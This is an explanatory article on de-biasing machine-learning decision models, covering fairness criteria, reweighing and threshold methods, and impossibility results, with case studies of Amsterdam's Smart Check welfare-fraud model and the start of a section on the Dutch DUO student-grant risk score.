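# The limits of de-biasing: fixed group categories, combined attributes and competing ideas of non-discrimination

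## What de-biasing does and what it needs to know first

De-biasing means changing a machine-learning model, its training data or the rule that turns its output into decisions, to reduce a measured difference between groups of people. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, employers to rank CVs, and public authorities to select benefit claims or tax returns for closer checks. Developers fit the models to records of past cases, so if past recruiters favoured men, a model fitted to their choices will tend to favour men too. The first methods for counteracting this date from the late 2000s, and free software toolkits such as AIF360 now include many de-biasing methods.

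Most de-biasing methods make some statistic equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The arithmetic is not hard, but someone first has to list the groups, decide which combinations of them to check, and decide what idea of non-discrimination the statistic should express.

### Outcomes, decisions and errors

Three variables are enough to describe most of these systems. The sensitive attribute, A, is a social characteristic such as sex, race or nationality. The outcome label, Y, is the outcome recorded as true in the data, for example that a borrower defaulted. The decision, D, is the model's prediction or decision. Many models first produce a score, R. The simplest rule for turning R into a decision, described in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), sets D = 1 if R is above a threshold and D = 0 otherwise.

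Both A and Y can be poor records of what they stand for. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) separate the sensitive attribute from the protected ground, which is the characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The attribute only represents that ground in the data, and it may be missing or guessed. Y has a similar problem in police data, where Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a negative label means a person was not caught, not that they never broke the law.

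Suppose a tax office uses a model to choose returns for audit. Y = 1 means the return contains a serious error, and D = 1 means the model flags it. Suppose the office later audits everybody, which real offices rarely do, so it learns Y even for the returns the model did not flag. Here are invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (error, flagged) | 300 | 150 |
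| False negatives (error, not flagged) | 100 | 50 |
| False positives (no error, flagged) | 75 | 100 |
| True negatives (no error, not flagged) | 525 | 700 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive, is 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of A, Y and D to be the same for every value of A. Several such statistics can be calculated from the table.

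| Statistic | Calculation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | flagged ÷ everyone | 37.5% | 25% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without an error | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 20% | 40% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 7.5% | 10% |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions: P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2). The tax model misses it by 12.5 percentage points. Its false positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A), are equal, so a taxpayer with a correct return runs the same risk of a pointless audit in either group. The model also catches 75% of the faulty returns in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*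 (2016) and that requires both of these rates to match. (Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires a match only among people whose true outcome is positive.)

The false discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | D = 1, A), measures the same mistakes as a share of flagged returns. It is 40% in group 2, twice the 20% in group 1. The model also fails calibration, which requires that the same score correspond to the same observed outcome rate in every group. The tax model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Among flagged returns, 80% contain an error in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Among unflagged returns, 16% contain an error in group 1 and about 7% in group 2.

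So whether a model is equal depends on which row one reads. This happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Grazioso and colleagues recount that journalists at ProPublica looked at defendants who had not reoffended and found that the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true because, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise both its error rates and its false discovery rate, except in special cases.

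### Three places to intervene

A developer who has chosen a criterion can work towards it before, during or after training.

Before training, the thing to change is the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every record a weight. The weight is the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has:

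W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(A = a, Y = y)

In their example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points. Women are half of the applicants and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so if success were independent of sex, successful women would make up 30% of the applicants. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. Each rejected woman gets a weight of 0.67, each successful man 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. With these weights, both sexes have a success rate of 60%, and the developer trains an ordinary model on the weighted data.

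Kamiran and Calders also describe a blunter method called massaging. They rank the applicants with a preliminary model, then relabel the highest-ranked rejected woman as a success and the lowest-ranked successful man as a rejection. In a dataset of ten, one such swap closes the gap. A third variant duplicates and deletes borderline records. They tested this variant on US census data, using a decision tree to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in the predictions fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The loss of accuracy is modest, at least if the labels used to measure it can be trusted, which Kamiran and Calders themselves call debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

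During training, the developer can leave the data alone and add a constraint. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the model with the fewest errors among those that stay within a tolerance ε. For demographic parity the problem is:

minimise P(D ≠ Y) subject to |P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every value a

Their algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty and works in rounds, raising the penalty for groups that violate the constraint. The penalty changes the loss assigned to a positive or negative prediction on each training example, and an ordinary learning algorithm then retrains with the new losses. The rounds stop once changing either the penalties or the model would gain little. The final classifier chooses at random among the models from the successive rounds.

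The tolerance ε limits each group's distance from the overall average, so two groups can differ by as much as 2ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on de-biasing methods, explains this for users of the AIF360 version. The tax model flags 31.25% of all returns, and each group's rate is 6.25 percentage points from that average, so the model would pass unchanged with ε = 0.0625.

After training, the developer keeps the model and changes the thresholds. Hardt and colleagues give each group its own:

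D = 1 if R > t(A)

Equal opportunity needs only two fixed thresholds, one for each group. Equalized odds is harder because both error rates have to match, and there may be no pair of thresholds that achieves this at a useful level. In that case, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds within a group and toss a weighted coin for people whose scores fall between them. The result can be no more accurate than the model is on the group it predicts worst. They see this as an advantage because a decision-maker whose model predicts poorly for one group loses accuracy overall, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group.

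None of the three methods is better than the others in every respect. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, models trained on preprocessed data still showed substantial gaps between groups. Changing thresholds has provable guarantees, but it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and a bank or employer may not have that information.

### What all three take as given

Every formula above contains A. It appears in the weights, and each of its values has its own constraint and its own threshold. The AIF360 function for reweighing also requires the user to supply two arguments, the privileged groups and the unprivileged groups. Kusner and colleagues write that the decision whether an attribute is protected "is taken as a primitive in any given problem".

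The methods require that A has a finite list of possible values, that each person has one of them, and that this value is known and correct. Each of these four conditions can fail.

The list has to be finite because a computer must check its entries one by one. In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025), demographic parity produces one constraint for each combination of group and possible prediction, and equalized odds multiplies that number by the number of true outcomes. Kamiran and Calders use only two values per attribute. For an attribute with more, they suggest merging every value except the disadvantaged one, so an "ethnicity" column might become Black and everybody else. The measurement then no longer shows gaps between the merged groups.

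In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues note that the different ways developers can group ages can lead to very different results. They also mention people of mixed race, who fall into a single category or none when the data allows only one value for race per person.

The demographic attribute A is often unknown. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that most methods assume complete demographic data over a limited set of groups, an assumption that often fails in practice. EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. Some people also decline to answer. According to a figure Wang and colleagues cite, 14% of teenage Meta users share their complete profiles.

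Errors in the column matter too. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) presents the threshold method of Hardt and colleagues with the explicit assumption that the true attribute of every data point is known. If a random tenth of the people in each group in the tax office example carried the other group's label, the office would measure flag rates of 36.25% and 26.25%, a gap of 10 points instead of the real 12.5. An office that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points would then approve the model. Errors that are not random, such as those in a database that mislabels mainly recent immigrants, can make the measured gap too small or too large.

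Wang and colleagues review methods that partly address some of these problems by working without complete data. Some infer A from other information, such as where a person lives. Others drop the group list and improve results for whichever set of people the model currently serves worst. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak link between the inferred and the real attribute leads to over- or underestimates of the gap, and that the worst-served set may be a collection of misclassified cases that doesn't correspond to any social group. Methods that infer A also still need a list of values to choose from.

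### Why deleting the attribute does not solve the problem

Fairness through unawareness means removing A from the model's inputs. It fails when other features are proxies, meaning that they carry information about A. A postcode can carry information about ethnicity, for example, and a part-time job about sex. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. No single proxy has to be strong, since a model can combine many weak ones.

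Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute by training decision trees on four datasets, with and without it, and comparing the gap in positive predictions between the two groups.

| Dataset | Gap with A | Gap without A |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| US census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| US communities and crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

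Deletion halved the gap on the Dutch data, but on the US income data the gap grew slightly. The developer cannot tell which of these has happened without A.

Deletion can also create a disparity. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who uses car colour and ignores race will overcharge them. If the model includes race, a linear regression can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, leaving the part that tracks aggressive driving.

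### Definitions that do not compare groups

Two other families of definition start from the individual. They avoid comparing group averages, but each needs something in place of the group list.

Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment. If M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x receives each possible outcome, the condition is:

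distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues prove a good deal about what follows from d, but they do not supply it. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they call access to such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which one applicant has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and another has a master's degree and the same experience. Deciding how far apart these two are means deciding much of what the definition was supposed to settle.

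Counterfactual fairness asks whether the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Kusner and colleagues write it as:

P(D(A←a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision d and every other value a′, where X stands for the person's remaining recorded features and D(A←a′) for the decision after setting A to a′. To calculate the right-hand side one needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from A, from other features and from unobserved background factors. The calculation first estimates the background factors for this person from what the data show. It then replaces the value of A and works out how the other features, and finally the decision, would have changed. Regoli and colleagues warn that such models rest on strong and often unverifiable assumptions, and philosophers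 dispute whether attributes like race can serve as causes in them at all. The definition also still needs a list of values for A, since otherwise there is no a′ to substitute.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Legal terms for discrimination do not correspond exactly to any of these formulas. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. EU law allows it only under exceptions written into the law.

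Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the US, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a lender that bases its decisions on income may disadvantage women, because income correlates with sex. Whether this is indirect discrimination then depends on whether the lender has a good enough reason to use income.

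De-biasing can bring the aims of avoiding direct and indirect discrimination into conflict. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduces an indirect disadvantage but openly uses the protected ground. Kamiran and Calders want their models to make decisions without the protected ground because the organisation may otherwise have to answer in court for what they call reverse discrimination. Regoli and colleagues list as an open problem whether one may discriminate directly to prevent indirect discrimination.

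### Three questions for the cases

Both outside critics and people in industry ask who fixes the groups and what happens to people whom the list leaves out or sorts wrongly. *Fair Enough?* has five authors, four of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In it, Regoli and colleagues list eight open points that they regard as mostly societal decisions, including the identification of protected groups, the collection of sensitive data and the choice of categories.

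A model that satisfies a fairness criterion for sex and for race can still fail it for Black women. Such a model has marginal fairness, which means equality for each attribute taken separately, but not necessarily for subgroups that combine attributes. There is soon too little data to check every subgroup, because two sexes, five ethnic categories and six age bands already make 60 of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measurements frequently report violations that are essentially noise in small combined groups, and miss real disparities in large ones.

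Hardt and colleagues prove that there are limits to which ideas of non-discrimination a statistic can express if it uses only A, Y and the model's score. They describe two imaginary lenders. The first lender's best score combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. The second lender's best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups but is the only thing that affects repayment. Most people would object more to the first practice than to the second. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so every group fairness criterion gives the same result for both lenders.

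## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built a real model similar to the invented tax office's in the audit example. Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) scored applications for welfare benefits and picked out those that staff should investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

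Few de-biasing projects have such a full public record. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Data protection law prevented it from sharing records of individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the results in its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the newsroom wrote with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, gives the accounts of the people involved.

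### The model and its labels

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and can pass a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home, which may delay payment. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first selection so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and to save €2.4 million. The city also wanted the model to be fairer than its caseworkers. Fairness was a sensitive issue because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants.

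Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The model finally converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and applications above 0.56 went to investigators. Staff could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score, but not whether that contribution reflected the assets themselves or other characteristics of people who tend to have few of them.

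The 15 inputs included earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes.

The city used about 3,400 past investigations for the outcome label. Y = 1 meant that an application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted staff could interpret in different ways. The city also knew that the label might carry over old prejudices.

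### Choosing the false positive share

The city then chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. This is the percentage of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. The city chose it because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only has to investigate the people the model flags and know the size of each group. For the false positive rate, it must also know how many unflagged applications were in order, and normally nobody investigates those. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that an authority cannot reliably estimate false positive or false negative rates without further assumptions if it has outcomes only for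 people it chose to check. Checking a random sample would fix this, but some of the data professionals Weerts interviewed found random checks hard to justify to inspectors, who see little point in visiting people whose applications are almost certainly in order.

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first test, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

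The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which authorities rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern and fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

### Recovering the base rates

Lighthouse Reports published four statistics for the first model.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
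| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often even though nationality was not one of its 15 inputs, so those inputs together must have carried a good deal of information about it. Three of the four rows show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. The exception is the false discovery rate, which was worse for Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often wrong.

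The table does not list the base rates, but they can be calculated from it. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order. So 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants had applications in order, and the base rate was 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0% in order and a base rate of 47.0%. With the base rates, one can fill in all four cells for an imagined 1,000 people in each group.

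| Per 1,000 people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Investigation-worthy, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| In order, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| In order, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

Probably far fewer than half of Amsterdam's welfare applications deserve an investigation. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. If fewer than half of those investigations found something wrong, confirmed cases made up less than 3.5% of beneficiaries, close to the 3% of applications that an advisory council of benefit recipients described as fraudulent.

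The base rates are so much higher because the data come largely from people a caseworker already suspected. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports does not state which of its datasets the four percentages describe, but base rates of 47% and 60% look like those of investigated people rather than applicants in general.

This selection may also explain part of the difference between 60% and 47%. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds than non-Dutch applicants, more of the Dutch investigations would find nothing. The Dutch base rate in the records would then be lower even if both groups made errors equally often. The city's finding that caseworkers more often investigated Dutch nationals without cause fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real difference in error rates between the groups. Weerts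 points out that one cannot tell from a dataset alone whether a link between a personal characteristic and the label reflects an existing inequality or a poor label.

### Why the criteria cannot all hold

The four statistics conflict because the two groups have different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FDR its false discovery rate and TPR its true positive rate, which is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. In the table, TPR is 354 ÷ 597 = 59.2% for non-Dutch applicants and 209 ÷ 470 = 44.4% for Dutch applicants.

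The wrongly flagged make up FPR × (1 − p) of a group, and the rightly flagged make up TPR × p. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of wrong flags for every right one. That number is also FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), so:

FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p]

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR

For the two groups in Amsterdam:

Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

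Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

Both match the published false positive rates. (This checks only the algebra, since p and TPR come from the same published figures.)

If the city had built a model with the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate in both groups, the second and third factors would match, but the first would still be 1.482 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.888 for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would therefore have to be 1.67 times that for Dutch applicants. Adjusting the model cannot change this, because the first factor depends only on the base rates. A model that catches at least some faulty applications can equalise all three statistics only if the base rates are equal or if it never flags anyone wrongly.

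Demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, has a similar problem. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of its applications that are faulty (its base rate), and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their flag rates differ by the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). When the base rates differ, the flag rates can be equal only if the model flags faulty and correct applications equally often, which would make it useless.

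The city's own criterion also depends on the base rate, since the false positive share equals FPR × (1 − p). If the city had lowered the share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch 13.7%, their false positive rate would have been 13.7 ÷ 40.3 = 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, those who were not Dutch would still have been more likely to be flagged. But this gap depends on the very high base rates. If 4% of one group and 3% of the other deserved investigation, equal false positive shares would mean nearly equal false positive rates.

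Some of the criteria can be met at the same time. The false positive share equals the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a model that equalises those two rates across groups also equalises the share, whatever the base rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity for the false positive rate in 2017, as part of the dispute over the risk tool COMPAS. In the COMPAS data, a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants had a recorded new offence. Given this difference, if a high-risk rating is equally reliable for both groups, the false positive rate must be higher for Black defendants, unless the tool also catches a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffend. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result about three conditions for risk scores: calibration, equal average scores across groups for people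 who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Neither theorem establishes which criteria a court should care about.

The theorem rules out full equality on all the criteria at once, but a developer who starts far from equality may be able to improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports goes beyond what the theorem implies when it compares de-biasing to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

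The published figures provide a counterexample. If one in five of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants were cancelled at random, right and wrong flags would fall in the same proportion, so on average the false discovery rate would not change. The other three statistics for the group would fall by a fifth.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | After cancelling a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
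|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Three gaps shrink and none grows, which shows that narrowing one gap does not always widen another. Even the gap in true positive rates falls, from 14.8 points to 3.0, because the model now misses more faulty applications from non-Dutch applicants. No city should adopt this rule, because it discards correct flags and treats people differently by nationality.

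The theorem begins to matter as the two groups' error rates approach equality. If non-Dutch applicants had the same true and false positive rates as Dutch applicants, 28.2% of their flags would be wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants, and the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6.3 to 11.4 points. According to Lighthouse Reports, something similar happened when the city corrected its model. The difference in false positives shrank, while the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

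### Reweighting by nationality

The team expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained, so it turned to reweighting, the preprocessing method of Kamiran and Calders. Among cases worth investigating, the team gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. It did the opposite among cases that were in order.

The weights can be close to 1. For example, if the two groups are equally large and have the base rates of 59.7% and 47.0%, the standard formula gives investigation-worthy cases a weight of 0.89 in the first group and 1.13 in the second. Cases that are in order get weights of 1.16 and 0.88. In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 53.4%.

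This worked on the test data. The false positive share became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the national register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

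Reweighting removes the association between group and label from the training data. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, not towards the city's chosen statistic, the false positive share. That share may improve as a side effect, but someone has to measure whether it does.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had the condition the model should detect. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this increase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer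 who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed.

Ionescu and colleagues have medicine in mind, where a missed case means a patient goes without care. For a welfare applicant, a missed case is at first a relief, because nobody asks for bank statements, but it can lead to debt if the city later discovers the error and reclaims the money. Smart Check was partly meant to prevent such debts. Ionescu and colleagues also assume in their simulations that the labels are correct. If Amsterdam's records overstated errors among non-Western applicants, lower scores for that group would be a correction, but the city had no independent labels to check whether the records did so.

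The team corrected for nationality only. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew after the reweighting. The city did not notice because it had not analysed the results by whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the effect when it asked for separate figures for parents.

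Lighthouse Reports describes this as a second unavoidable trade-off, in addition to the one between criteria. The evidence that this one is unavoidable is weaker. New weights change the curves that the model learns for assets, addresses and its other inputs, which can shift the scores of any group that shares the relevant features. In Amsterdam, the changes happened to disadvantage parents. No theorem implies that this had to happen, and a developer who had thought of parents could have added a constraint for them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

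### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran incoming applications through the corrected model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but began in April according to the city. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

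The city's account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to the final evaluation published there, Smart Check seemed to outperform the earlier way of selecting applications and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts cannot both be right about performance, and the sources also disagree about what the model was compared with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which would have left no human decisions from the same period to compare it with, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications.

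Investigations increased because the city had trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases were positive, then applied it to applicants among whom positive cases were rare. If 7% of applications deserve investigation and the model has the error rates for Dutch applicants from the first test, then among 1,000 applicants it would flag 31 of the 70 faulty applications and 240 of the 930 correct ones. Almost nine in ten flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

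The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The threshold may have contributed, since moving it can also change the gap between groups. The summer 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021 and certainly differed from the previously investigated people in the training data. Disparities can change considerably over time even within one organisation. In an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found that the gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

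The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had more often investigated without cause. City staff decided which flags counted as mistakes, so differences in how they judged the cases could have affected the result. The published totals are not enough to test this.

The difference could also be due to chance. A figure like "22% more likely" is hard to interpret without knowing how common wrong flags were. If the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, the difference would be about 18 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between them only about one time in thirty. Weerts reports that some organisations want guidance on statistical tests when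 they have little data or many groups to compare.

The data also have problems. City staff could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. Their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although Lighthouse Reports considers the results the same in substance. Lighthouse Reports never saw individual records, so it had to trust the totals the city sent.

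The pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a bias test on old cases and fail one on new applicants, but it does not show that reweighting caused the new bias. To find out whether it did, the city would have had to run the original and the reweighted model on the same applicants, with enough random checks to learn the outcomes of people neither model flagged.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

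### Whether the city should have built it

Some of the people Smart Check would score had opposed it long before anyone measured its share of false positives in the pilot. In late 2021 the city began consulting the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. Its members objected to variables such as year of birth, to the use of everyone's personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

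De-biasing can address the first of these objections but not the other two. If an algorithm is a disproportionate way to look for errors in 3% of applications, it remains so when its mistakes fall equally on all groups. The city had a partial answer, since its caseworkers already read every application and the model used information the city already held. The city also hoped to investigate fewer people, but that depended on the model being more accurate than caseworkers, and the two accounts of the pilot disagree on whether it was.

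In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for the digital rights network EDRi, Balayn and Gürses argue that de-biasing in general treats discrimination as a statistical matter and lets a system's provider decide what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough about it. They recommend that any evaluation of bias in a system's outcomes also assess the system's purpose. Their objection to the provider's power is somewhat weaker in Amsterdam, where the provider was an elected government rather than a technology company. Still, the council members, who answer to voters, learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, when officials had already chosen the statistic and the attribute to correct. De Zwart raised the question of purpose more concretely, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

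Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, gives the strongest reply. Stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and de Zwart's concerns about hidden combinations of characteristics also apply to them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, accepts that the human process was biased and says her group had always called the existing system discriminatory.

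Berkers is right that the model should be compared with the caseworkers, not with an unbiased process. But that comparison does not clearly favour the model. The reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers on the old applications, but in the pilot it made errors in the same direction as theirs. A fairer model would also not have answered the Participation Council, which objected to welfare recipients being treated with suspicion, whether by a model or by caseworkers.

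The city did at least plan to learn more about its human process. Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a trial in which staff would keep checking people based on specific signals and add random checks. Random checks show how often errors occur among people nobody suspected, a group about which the records behind Smart Check held almost no information.

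## Dutch student-grant checks and a group that was not recorded

Amsterdam could test Smart Check for bias by nationality because it had its applicants' nationality on file. For about eleven years, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk score that made home visits more likely for students with a non-European background. DUO kept no record of migration background, so its data did not show this.

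Dutch students can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. Some register at an address where they don't live, and from 2012 to June 2023 DUO scored every recipient to decide where to look for them. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the formula:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ depends on the student's age and distance from the parents, and runs from 120 for a teenager in the same postcode as the parents to 5 for a student of 25 or older who lives over 50 km away. R₃ adds as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on how old they were when they registered away from home.

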